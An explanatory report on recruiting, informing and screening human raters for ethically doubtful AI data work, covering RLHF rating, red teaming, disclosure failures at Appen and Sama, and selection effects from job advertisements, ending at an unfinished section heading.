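# Recruiting and sustaining human raters for ethically ambiguous AI oversight work

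## What the work is, who does it and why it is morally doubtful

AI developers rely on people to label data, score their models' replies, provoke harmful outputs and review what a system does once the public is using it. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, calls this "data work". The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, prefers "data enrichment", which it defines as preparing data for machine learning in ways that need human judgement, and *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins, 2023) follows that usage. A rater is anyone a company pays or asks to do any of these tasks.

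A rating task is ethically ambiguous if a reasonable rater could think it wrong because of the material, the act, the purpose or the conditions. Much rating, such as drawing a box around a pedestrian or correcting a transcript, is morally unremarkable. Developers cannot simply drop the ambiguous tasks. To train a chatbot not to encourage self-harm, for example, somebody has to decide which replies encourage it.

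### How human judgements enter an AI system

GIZ describes the work as a cycle. Workers first collect and clean text, images, audio and video. Annotators then turn this material into training data, for example by marking the sentiment of a sentence or the outline of an object in the road. After training, evaluators check the model's outputs for accuracy and safety. The cycle repeats when the model's performance drifts or it is used in a new context.

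For chatbots, the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two or more replies to the same request and choose the best, or score each one. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these judgments. The chatbot then produces many more replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that score well. A limited set of human judgments therefore affects a far larger number of replies, and the chatbot can pick up biases that the raters share.

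凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on people who train AI for a living, reports that chatbots trained on ratings of this kind became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs and a model can learn from the results. Financial analyses and advertisements have no comparable test, so developers began paying professionals to write tests for them. Katya, a former marketing writer who appears in the feature under a pseudonym, joined several hundred people on one such project. In tasks that took hours each, they wrote requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each request and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

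The industry calls such a list a rubric. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing one to designing the bar exam. A model can then apply the rubric to any number of replies, and in 2026 models grade much of the output this way. People still write the rubrics, compare a sample of the automatic grades with their own, settle cases on which the graders disagree, and look for failures that no rubric covers.

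Some of the remaining human work is very fine-grained. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by the pseudonymous circe, describes a mathematics student who gives a model a problem with a single final answer, along with that answer. The model tries to reconstruct the reasoning. The student marks the first line that fails and writes the correct step, and the model tries again from there. It usually needs three or four corrections. Other mathematicians must approve each problem. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker whose team of 40 contractors writes instructions about fictional cases, while a different team reviews the model's replies.

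Another kind of work is red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output so that developers can find the fault and fix it. Software can generate many of the attacks, but people still supply the ideas and judge the results. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) convened a workshop on this division of labour. Its agenda, set out in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, included scenario libraries, role prompts for red teamers and ways of calibrating automated efforts against human expertise. People also monitor systems after release. In her second project, for example, Katya assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

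Project managers also have to check the raters, often by mixing gold items, which have preset answers, into the ordinary work. A rater who misses too many may get retraining or lose access to the project. Gold items work well when the answer is beyond dispute, such as whether a picture contains a bicycle, but less well for a borderline reply about suicide, where the preset answer is one more person's judgement.

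### Four sources of moral doubt

The most familiar source of moral doubt is the material raters have to view. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, reports that annotators in India view about 800 videos a day, many containing pornography, sexual assault, child abuse or graphic violence. Over an eight-hour day, that would be one video every 36 seconds. Text can be as bad. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a former moderator who read up to 700 sexually explicit or violent passages a day. Besides risking psychological harm, a rater may feel that nobody should look at a victim's abuse for any reason.

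Red teaming is morally doubtful because of what the tester has to do. To find out whether a chatbot will coach a user in self-harm, a tester has to pose as someone who wants the coaching and, if the chatbot refuses, find a more persuasive way to ask. This puts no user in danger and may protect real users later. But the tester has practised deceit and may have created instructions for causing harm, whereas an annotator labels what a stranger wrote.

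A rater can also find a task harmless but worry about what it is for. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project on the Telus platform that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. The listing did not name the client, so the people in the videos could not tell whether the footage would serve a surveillance product or something innocent. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* notes that the customers for data work include defence agencies, and Dias recounts a case in which workers in Africa unknowingly helped a US military unit. A task's purpose can also trouble people for personal reasons. Katya had lost her work to ChatGPT, and the offer to train a model to do that same work depressed her.

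Working conditions are a final source of moral doubt. AFP (2025) interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Dias puts average pay for such work in Brazil below $2 an hour and says workers must often sign non-disclosure agreements before they start. Better-paid workers have grievances too. The mathematics student in circe's essay saw a rate of $50 an hour advertised, but half of his assigned tasks were reviews at $25, and he earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly. A rater may value a project's aim and still think it wrong to take part when workers are treated this way.

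Different doubts call for different remedies. Higher pay addresses doubts about working conditions, but not doubts about contributing to a weapons project. Fuller disclosure can either resolve or confirm a doubt about the work's purpose. One job may also raise several doubts at once. A rater who reviews private recordings from smart glasses for low pay, without knowing what the company will do with them, has at least three reasons for doubt.

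### Who does the work

Platform crowdworkers take tasks online as independent contractors. The platform typically pays them per task, and only if the client accepts the result, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 study for the Dutch research centre SOMO. Amazon advertises a pool of more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, its crowdwork marketplace. Hawkins reported in 2023 that about three quarters of Mechanical Turk's workers lived in the US and that mean pay was around $3 an hour, so low pay is not confined to poor countries.

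Vendor staff work for an outsourcing company, or data vendor, that sells their labour to developers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a worker it calls Grace, who worked nights for Sama in Nairobi on AI systems for Meta. She checked in by biometric scan at 10 p.m. and worked until 6 a.m. under two tracking systems, one of which logged her bathroom breaks. In April 2026, after Meta ended the engagement, Sama announced that it was making her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries, counting both outsourcing firms and crowdwork platforms, but this count is based on public information and is probably too low.

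Credentialed specialists are doctors, lawyers, programmers, scientists and other professionals who contribute expertise, usually as contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and above, along with shrinking time limits. The largest figures for this group come from the companies that sell its work. Mercor claimed about 30,000 working professionals a week and Scale AI more than 700,000 people in all, according to a March 2026 feature excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Mercor's chief executive has since put its network at over 100,000, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor's two figures presumably differ because the first counts people working in a given week and the second counts everyone in the network. Other data workers have degrees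 too, and an American data worker in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* calls it a common misconception that data workers have little education.

In-house teams are employees of the developer. Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers' Association in Kenya, told Arends that direct employment by Meta would mean good pay and protection from the harms of the work. This is her expectation rather than a measured result. The size of in-house teams is unknown, and Silva notes that developers rarely reveal whether they do the work in-house or through intermediaries.

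Estimates of the whole workforce vary enormously:

- GIZ (2026) speaks of "millions" of workers, concentrated in the Global South.
- Oxford Economics, in a December 2025 study for Scale AI, credited the industry with earnings for nearly 200,000 people and a further 9,000 full-time jobs. Combs (2025), in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*, points out that the sponsor has a commercial interest in the result.
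- Scry AI, a US firm, estimated at least 200,000 annotators in India's rural towns and villages, according to The Week, and called this roughly half of the world total.
- Deel, a hiring and payroll company, counted more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations in 2025, with 58% of them in the US, as ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports.

These figures cannot all describe the same population. Scry AI's estimate implies some 400,000 annotators worldwide, fewer than Amazon advertises on one platform. Deel reports an American majority, while GIZ describes a workforce in the Global South, probably because Deel's data cover formal contracts and leave out most piecework. Registered accounts also outnumber active workers, and one person may hold several, as Fuentes does. None of the estimates separates out the people who do ethically ambiguous tasks.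 It is safer to treat each number as a count of a category defined by one company or researcher than to add the numbers together.

### Five outcomes and an invented project

Whether a way of recruiting or managing raters works depends on which of five outcomes is measured. Participation is whether people accept an offer, and which people do. Persistence is how long a rater continues with a task. Felt responsibility is how far a rater believes the consequences are their own doing, which may differ from who is held accountable. Candour is a rater's willingness to report what they think, including doubt, disagreement, mistakes and refusal. Error is how far a rater's judgements are from the correct ones or, where no correct answer exists, from the best available standard. It includes both random mistakes and consistent bias in one direction.

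The later calculations use an invented project, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer has 12,000 chatbot replies about violence and self-harm and wants to know which are dangerous. Three raters judge each reply separately, and each judgement takes one minute. That makes 36,000 judgements, or 600 hours of work. With 40 raters, each makes 900 judgements over 15 hours.

Suppose the developer advertises the job as "evaluating chatbot conversations" and leaves out the subject. Participation will probably be higher than with a frank advertisement, but some recruits will want to leave when they see the first replies about suicide. If ten of the 40 stop halfway, they leave 4,500 judgements undone, and each of the remaining 30 has to make 1,050 instead of 900. The vague advertisement then raises participation but lowers persistence, and exposes the raters who stay to more of the material.

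The developer might then offer a bonus to everyone who finishes. More raters will stay, including some who have stopped reading carefully, so errors may increase even as completion rates improve. Gold items, which have preset answers, would catch some of these errors, but they would also teach raters which answers the developer wants. If access to paid work depends on the score, a rater who thinks a preset answer is wrong is safer giving the expected label than reporting the disagreement. Agreement with the gold items then rises because raters are less candid, and the developer no longer learns when a preset answer is mistaken.

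Raters have other reasons to keep quiet. Silva cites media reports from September 2025 that workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's Gemini models, lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Grace told Arends that her employer searched for people who might have talked to journalists about the smart-glasses footage. A project manager in such a workplace may receive few complaints and wrongly conclude that the raters are content.

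Felt responsibility is harder to class as good or bad. A rater who believes that a wrong label could contribute to a death may read more slowly and object to a poor instruction. The same belief may make the rater quit after an hour or lie awake afterwards. Moral framing (telling raters that the task serves a good cause) could affect all five outcomes at once. It may attract people to the invented project and keep them there, but it may also make them less willing to say that a label, or the project itself, seems wrong.

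## Telling people what the work contains and what it is for

The person who writes a developer's job advertisement for raters decides how much they can knowingly agree to. The writer can disclose five things, each of which a rater needs for a different decision: what the material contains, what the labels are for, which client will receive them, how the work may harm the rater, and any later change in the task.

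A rater can't agree to see particular content unless the task description says what it is. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a composite example, based on documented cases, of a worker who accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide crisis line. The task brings back symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and the worker cannot sleep for days. Even raters who know the content may not know the likely harm, because a person who can read one such message calmly may not foresee the effect of reading several hundred.

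A person who transcribes recordings in Somali can tell whether the recordings are upsetting, but not whether the transcripts will improve a translation app or an interception system. Telling raters the purpose may not be enough either, because speech recognition does much the same job in a hospital as in an air force, and a rater may accept one client and refuse the other. A rater's agreement to one task also does not cover whatever the developer asks for later.

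### What Appen's workers knew

In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British non-profit newsroom, reported on Appen, an Australian company that sells language data for training AI systems and claims a workforce of a million people. The Pulitzer Center carries the report as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The journalists examined defence contracts and interviewed gig workers and nine former Appen managers.

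Appen told none of its gig workers that they might be working for the US military. Hassan (a pseudonym), who worked on Somali projects, received instructions for each task but was not told where the data was going. Ismail (also a pseudonym) left Somalia as a child and began transcribing Somali audio for Appen while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. The recordings arrived as unconnected fragments, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends used to ask one another what the work was about, but they never found out. Will, who managed teams of Somali workers, knew that some projects were for military agencies and generally thought they were peaceful. But on one project he felt "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers.

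TBIJ saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies awarded between 2005 and 2020. Three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, worth $287,500, covered language data for a "tactical language interpreter". One of them mentions the Rivet Joint, a surveillance aircraft that intercepts communications. Two other contracts mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of transcribed telephone conversations for building speech recognition. The other was for an Air Force research project on speech and audio technology for military use.

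This evidence shows that Appen sold language data to the US military and hired Somali speakers in Kenya without telling them about its military customers. It does not connect any particular worker's task to a military contract. TBIJ could not determine whether Ismail's projects served a defence client, found no evidence linking the Somali contracts to the Rivet Joint, and does not know how the Air Force used the data it bought for the aircraft. Appen did not respond to questions, and one military unit answered a freedom of information request with 720 blacked-out pages. Ismail remembered audio from news reports and public meetings, which does not obviously match a database of telephone calls. The headline therefore goes further than the evidence. Kauffman (2026) goes further still in *Done Data Work*, writing that the workers contributed to surveillance of Palestine and Venezuela.

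Appen's business model makes the question harder because the company builds a catalogue of speech and text datasets and sells from it, so the same recordings could go to a phone maker and to an air force. When a transcriber starts work, Appen may not know who the final customer will be. It could still tell workers that it sells to military agencies and might sell this dataset to one. That would probably have mattered to some Somali refugees, because US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007 and, the monitoring group Airwars estimates, have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers' Association told TBIJ that workers who find out later keep blaming themselves.

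From late 2016, Kauffman herself marked cranes, whales and tortoises in satellite and aerial images for GeoHIVE, a client on Mechanical Turk, and enjoyed it. Several years later, GeoHIVE instructed her to mark border crossings in a desert, at 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 images. She stopped after a few sets, looked into GeoHIVE's owner, Maxar Intelligence, and found contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. She does not know what happened to her labels, so her case too rests partly on inference.

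TBIJ's earlier 2024 investigation found a clearer link between the task and its use. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* recounts that workers in East Africa and South Asia uploaded photographs and drew boxes around people in CCTV footage. Their work fed facial recognition systems that the Russian authorities used to find and detain dissidents.

### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

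Raters may know who the client is and still lack information they need. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's annotators in Nairobi were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate* (2026) reports that the annotators described people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. In one clip, the wearer put the glasses on a bedside table, and the wearer's wife came in and undressed.

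Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Shocking! Meta Ray-Ban AI Smart Glasses Users Are Being Watched Having Sex* that the newspapers interviewed 32 Sama employees, all anonymous. Only nine of them annotated material for Meta, too few to show how common such clips were. Other evidence also supports the central claim. Meta's policy allows people to review users' interactions with its AI, and a former Meta employee quoted in The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* confirmed that the automatic blurring of faces sometimes fails, especially in difficult light.

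The dispute has since moved to regulators and courts. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation on 31 March, according to HapaKenya (2026). The Los Angeles Times article *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users' consent, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that more than 70 people have joined a proposed class action in California. Meta contests their allegations. It accepts that it may review data from people who use its AI and says it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

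A useful description of the content would include where the material came from and whether the people in it had agreed to human review, because an annotator who agrees to look at nudity cannot consent for someone who did not know that Meta's AI glasses were recording. One annotator thought that the people in the videos did not know, or they would not have recorded themselves. Asking afterwards was risky, according to a worker quoted in NDTV's *Using Meta AI Glasses*, who said that anyone who started asking questions was "gone".

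### How task designers decide what to disclose

On crowdwork platforms, the task designer, who writes and posts the task, usually decides what to tell workers about it. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, all but one in the US. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each designer talked through a task that contained sensitive material, most often hate speech or stereotyping, and explained what workers had learned about it beforehand. The researchers coded the transcripts for common themes. They studied risks to workers' well-being, so the results do not cover whether designers disclosed a task's purpose or client.

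When planning a task, designers guessed how much distressing material workers could bear, seldom drawing on anything workers had told them. One assumed that regular internet users were already hardened to it. Another worked with colleagues to set thresholds for different kinds of material, and a third considered whether enough of the material was negative to justify a warning.

The warnings varied just as much. Some designers thought an accurate task description was enough warning. Others preferred a vague phrase about "sensitive or controversial material", or put "toxicity" in a keyword field and left workers to interpret it. A few named the hate speech, or the fear and depression that the task might provoke. Several let workers decline at the start or leave midway. One of these promised that quitting would not affect workers negatively, but did not pay those who quit.

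Once a task was running, designers often inferred workers' distress from their answers, for example when the answers became short and vague. One designer learned of the distress only when a worker wrote that the content had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. Another believed workers exaggerated their complaints, and had stopped asking them for feedback. A third pointed out that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of the task, so workers who quit early never saw it.

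Few designers faced any penalty for disclosing too little. One described company guidelines with no consequences for breaking them, and all the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their studies from the stricter rules on human subjects.

Designers disagreed most sharply about data quality. Some believed that workers prepared for the material gave fuller answers and that a reputation for honesty attracted careful people. Others feared priming, in which something a person has just heard shapes their next judgement. One favoured describing a study of sensitive concerns as a study of opinions about a computer system. Another chose not to restrict recruitment to people who had opted in to sensitive tasks, because the study needed people whom the material would affect.

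Qian and colleagues call the choice between disclosure and data quality a "false binary" and note that little research has shown that disclosure does harm. However, their interviews cannot show that it is harmless, because they record only what designers said about their own conduct, and few of those designers worked in large commercial labelling operations.

### Where raters, designers and platforms disagree

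In *Worker Discretion Advised*, a largely overlapping team (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) then asked what better disclosure would look like. They held hour-long co-design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives, who helped to invent and revise a design. Each participant met a researcher alone, partly so that workers could speak freely about the people who control their access to work. Participants described their current practice and an ideal system, then criticised mock-ups.

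The mock-ups varied in three respects. Warnings ranged from a bare "sensitive" label to examples with a severity scale. Workers' control ranged from no opt-out to filters for particular topics. Support for designers ranged from a fixed template to suggestions from an AI tool. The researchers also carried some anonymised remarks from one session to the next, so the groups could respond to each other without meeting.

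| Decision | Workers | Task designers | Platform representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of sensitive tasks at sign-up | Many expected the platform to enforce it | Some feared having too few participants | Useful legal cover, but hard to guarantee |
| How specific a warning should be | Specific enough to decide on | Several feared that detail would deter people | One suggested giving percentages |
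| Who defines "sensitive" | Wanted clear definitions and consequences for poor warnings | Wanted the final say, often with suggestions | Used existing categories, but found severity subjective |
| Stopping midway | Wanted no penalty and some pay for work done | Wanted complete data, though some accepted part payment | Wanted to prevent large numbers from abandoning tasks |

People within each group also disagreed. Some workers wanted to filter out whole topics, while others feared losing work and preferred to judge each task by its warning. One designer argued that a responsible person describes the task accurately before worrying about recruitment. Another would pay more for severe tasks but not advertise the higher pay, in case it led people to skip the warning.

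A well-meant warning could fail because people understood the words differently. One designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers, while another thought of the warnings shown before films. Workers also did not always know their own limits. One realized only after a task showed a violent fight that they could not bear to see people injured.

A platform representative suggested telling workers that their chance of seeing harmful content was, say, 1 in 100. A rater could misread that as "probably not me", so the figure needs translating into a total for the whole job. In the invented project, each rater judges 900 replies, so a rate of 1 in 100 means about nine harmful replies, or about one every 100 minutes. If they are scattered at random, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%.

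The workers said they supported specific warnings, but nobody in the study tested different warnings on real recruits. Most of the designers and workers came through referrals, and all participants lived in the US, the UK or the EU, so the study included nobody in the position of Sama's annotators. Earlier research that Qian and colleagues cite also suggests that warnings can increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people with a history of trauma, so the better argument for a warning is that it lets people decline the work.

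### Reasons for withholding, and replies to them

A developer may not want competitors to learn about an unreleased product, and some government work is secret by law. Kauffman accepts this need for secrecy. She proposes that platforms, which already ask workers about their phones and musical tastes, also let them opt out of weapons and surveillance projects. This requires the developer to reveal the type of client and use, but no names. The type has to be specific enough to inform a worker's choice, since "language research" would cover both a dictionary and an interception system. If even the type of use is secret, the developer should give the work to staff who have knowingly accepted secret work, because crowdworkers have no way to agree to it.

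Concern about biased answers is a stronger reason for withholding information. If a study measures first reactions, telling people what the researchers expect can spoil it, and a stated purpose may also influence labels, which a later section examines. This concern justifies withholding a hypothesis, and sometimes a detailed purpose, but rarely the subject of the material, because a developer can reveal the subject without revealing the expected answer. For example, telling raters that some replies discuss suicide does not tell them which replies the developer considers dangerous.

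If the developer has a good reason to withhold something before the task, it can explain afterwards. *Locating Risk* allows that a thorough debriefing may suit studies involving deception better than full disclosure beforehand. A debriefing cannot undo exposure to a disturbing text, but it can leave raters some choice over how their work is used, provided they can withdraw their labels before the developer trains on them. An explanation after Appen had sold the data would have come too late to give Ismail that choice.

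Frank advertisements may also attract fewer people. Suppose a vague advertisement for the invented project draws 120 suitable applicants and a frank one draws 70. Either is enough if the developer needs 40. The smaller pool becomes a problem if it falls below 40, or if the people put off by the frank advertisement would have judged the material differently. Someone who has survived self-harm might avoid the frank advertisement but notice dangers that other raters miss. With the vague advertisement, that person would become a rater only if they stayed after seeing the material, perhaps because they needed the money. Needing the money is a poor basis for consent, and the developer could instead openly invite people with this experience.

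Layered disclosure answers most of these objections. Everyone sees a short notice describing the content, the likely harm, the type of client and the intended use. Applicants who want more can open examples and a fuller explanation, and the developer can share confidential details with those who agree to keep them private. The facts most likely to make someone refuse belong in the short notice, because many people will read nothing else.

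### From advertisement to renewed consent

For the invented project, the developer starts by having its own staff read 200 of the 12,000 replies at random. Suppose they find graphic detail in ten, or 5%. Each rater should then expect about 45 graphic replies among 900, although a sample of this size is compatible with anything from roughly 25 to 80. The advertisement might read:

> You will judge whether 900 chatbot replies about violence and self-harm are dangerous, which takes about 15 hours. All of the material is text, and 25 to 80 of the replies will probably contain graphic detail. A company will use your answers to train and test its consumer chatbot.

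Applicants next see two sample replies, an ordinary one and a graphic one. The graphic reply is hidden behind a description and a button so that nobody opens it by accident. The developer pays applicants for this time whether or not they continue. A brief sample cannot reproduce the effect of 15 hours of the work, but it helps applicants judge the content better than the word "sensitive" would.

The consent form has one question about reading the material and another about the use of the labels. It includes the client's name or, if that is confidential, the type of client. It also lists the uses the developer rules out, how much raters are paid if they stop early, and whom to contact with doubts. If the developer is withholding a hypothesis, the form includes a notice that an explanation will follow and a deadline for raters to withdraw their labels.

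Each session opens with a short reminder that describes the day's batch, explains how to skip a reply or stop, and lets raters change the topics they are willing to see. Qian and colleagues recommend offering this choice repeatedly instead of asking once at sign-up. Raters may not know their limits in advance, like the worker who learned of one only by crossing it.

The developer has to ask raters for consent again when the material, the task, the client or the use changes. For example, raters who agreed to read dangerous text while judging replies have not agreed to provoke it through red teaming. Those who decline the new work should be able to finish the original task on the original terms.

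A new use for finished labels also needs fresh consent. If the developer wants to sell them to a company that monitors schoolchildren's messages, and six of the 40 raters refuse, it has to leave their 5,400 of the 36,000 judgements out of the sale. If raters were assigned to replies at random, about 640 of the 12,000 replies would have fewer than two judgements left. The developer could pay willing raters to judge those replies again.

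## Choosing whom to recruit

The people who answer an advertisement are not a random sample of those who read it. Psychologists call this self-selection. It happens before the developer has assessed anyone, and a few words in the advertisement can change who applies.

### An advertisement for a study of "prison life"

In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, male students played guards and prisoners in a mock prison. The researchers assigned the roles at random and planned to run the experiment for two weeks, but they stopped it after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. Textbooks often cite the experiment as evidence that a powerful situation can make normal people cruel. In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the advertisement for participants had attracted normal people in the first place.

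In 2004, researchers advertised in six university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. Three ran the Stanford Prison Experiment's original ad almost unchanged. It asked for male students for "a psychological study of prison life", with the pay raised to $70 a day to match inflation. The ad in the other three left out the words "of prison life". Applicants completed a personality questionnaire and a background form, but never took part in a mock prison. The researchers dropped anyone who reported mental health problems, a criminal record, repeated fighting or theft, or a family history of psychological disorder or crime.

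The neutral advertisement brought in 61 eligible men within two weeks. The prison advertisement brought in only 18 from its three universities over a longer period, so the researchers had to run it at two of the other universities to reach 30. These 30 men scored higher than the 61 on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and social dominance (a preference for some groups ranking above others). They scored lower on empathy and altruism.

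The differences were modest. On a five-point scale, the gap was a quarter of a point for empathy and about two thirds of a point for aggressiveness. A statistical model using all seven traits correctly identified which advertisement 73 of the 91 men (80%) had answered. But guessing the neutral advertisement every time would have been right for 61 (67%), and the model identified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers.

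The applicants might have exaggerated their toughness because they thought a prison study needed tough men. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to answer the questionnaire as if they were applying for one study or the other. The two groups' answers did not differ on any trait. This result counts against the explanation, although imagining an application is easier than making one.

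A more serious limitation is that nobody saw how the volunteers would have behaved. Haney and Zimbardo, who ran the 1971 Stanford experiment, objected in 2009 that psychologists keep using personality to explain behaviour that situations cause. McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, replied that the experiment takes too little account of who enters a situation. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, argue that people in a role are unlikely to turn cruel unless leaders present cruelty as necessary for a noble cause. All three explanations could be partly true.

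Developers can learn from the prison study's applicants without settling the dispute about the guards. A red-teaming job advertised as "Make our chatbot say something monstrous" might attract different people than the same job advertised as "Find faults that could hurt our users." Someone low in empathy might read 900 replies about self-harm calmly but overlook what makes one of them dangerous. That is a conjecture, and the differences in the prison study are too small to justify rejecting individual applicants by personality. A developer could instead try both wordings and compare how well the people each one attracts do on a short paid task.

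Carnahan and McFarland suggest that similar people may weaken one another's restraint, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. This risk would be greater in a red team that shares ideas in a chat room than among raters who judge replies by themselves.

### An advertisement for a good cause

Mentioning a good cause can also change who applies. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) tested this by setting up a firm and hiring workers. The firm, HHL Solutions, paid people to analyse Google Street View pictures, according to the American radio station WFAE (2019). Some job seekers learned that the firm was dedicated to helping disadvantaged children, and the researchers also varied the wage.

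Hedblom and colleagues report that advertising work as socially oriented increased applications by 25% among more than 1,100 job seekers. They estimate that raising pay by 36%, from $11 an hour to almost $15, would have had a comparable effect. The workers this advertising attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes. FindLaw, summarising a podcast interview with List, puts their hourly productivity advantage at 10 to 25%. It also puts the increase in applications at about 33%, but the paper's 25% is the safer figure.

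Hedblom and colleagues found that higher wages and a message about the firm's social mission reinforced each other, and they recommend using both. Their experiment therefore doesn't justify cutting pay, although WFAE concludes that a firm with a social mission can pay much less and get much more. The workers whom the message attracted also valued their free time more, so a firm might have to pay them more to work extra hours.

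A new advertisement can improve results by attracting different people (a selection effect) or by changing how the same people work (a treatment effect). Hedblom and colleagues separated the two with a statistical model of workers' choices. A developer could separate them more simply by telling some recruits about the work's social purpose only after hiring them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters hired through a neutral advertisement get 80 of 100 test items right if they never hear about the work's purpose, and 82 if they learn about it once they have the job. Raters whose advertisement mentioned the purpose get 87. The message improves the work of people already hired by two points, and the other five points come from attracting different people, so repeating it to existing staff would achieve little.

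The experiment is unusually relevant because analysing street pictures is close to ordinary data work, but few people would think the task itself wrong. A good cause might persuade someone to apply for the invented project despite its subject, but they might leave after seeing the replies. Output and accuracy also don't measure candour.

### Screening for agreement with the researchers

Disputed cases make it hard for the developer to choose raters, because there is no agreed answer to test applicants against. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers who faced this problem sent their data vendor, Scale AI, written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. They warned that evaluating a model with the same people who had trained it was "perilous", because those people's approval might reflect quirks of the labelling process.

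OpenAI described a fuller procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and chose them on four criteria:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
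- Candidates ranked several model outputs for quality, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- Candidates wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers wanted a team that could recognise offence against many groups. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic characteristics, so they used the last question instead. They looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average score of 6 for the written replies, but did not apply these limits strictly.

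This selection let the researchers' judgement influence the labels before labelling began. The researchers then wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, and said that neither they nor their contractors were necessarily the right source of preferences. Most of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so disagreement between contractors often went unrecorded.

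OpenAI also hired some labellers from the same vendors without testing them. These untested labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, so the test did not produce a more uniform group. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, which is evidence that the model did not suit only the people who had trained it. But they were judging responses to all kinds of requests, and only about 7% of the requests used to train the reward model involved sensitive content, so their overall preference is weak evidence about cases where people's values differ.

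A test can remove those differences. Suppose 100 applicants for the invented project judge 40 replies. Everyone agrees with the researchers about 28 of them. On the other 12, which are borderline, 60 applicants share the researchers' view and 40 apply a stricter standard. The stricter applicants match the researchers on 28 of the 40 replies, or 70%, so a test with a firm 75% pass mark excludes them all.

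Without the test, a random group of three raters would include at least one stricter person about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Because the test screens those people out, every group agrees on the borderline replies, and the developer may conclude that these replies were easy. The pass mark may even require more agreement from applicants than researchers reach among themselves. The InstructGPT paper cites an earlier summarisation project in which researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, although that was a different task.

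Developers still need to turn away applicants who are careless or misunderstand the task. They can score applicants only on clear cases and use borderline ones to learn which views applicants hold and how well they explain them. Gold items, which have preset answers used to check raters' accuracy, raise the same problem once work has begun.

Current practice is harder to document. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of research on training from human feedback, describes developers checking how often labellers agree with each other and with experts, and keeping only those who often agree with the experts. By 2026 developers were also hiring people for their credentials, such as the doctors and lawyers who write rubrics. A credential is good evidence that someone knows the facts about an overdose, but weaker evidence of good judgment about how frankly a chatbot should discuss one, because two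 psychiatrists may reasonably disagree about that.

### Recruiting people whom the system may harm

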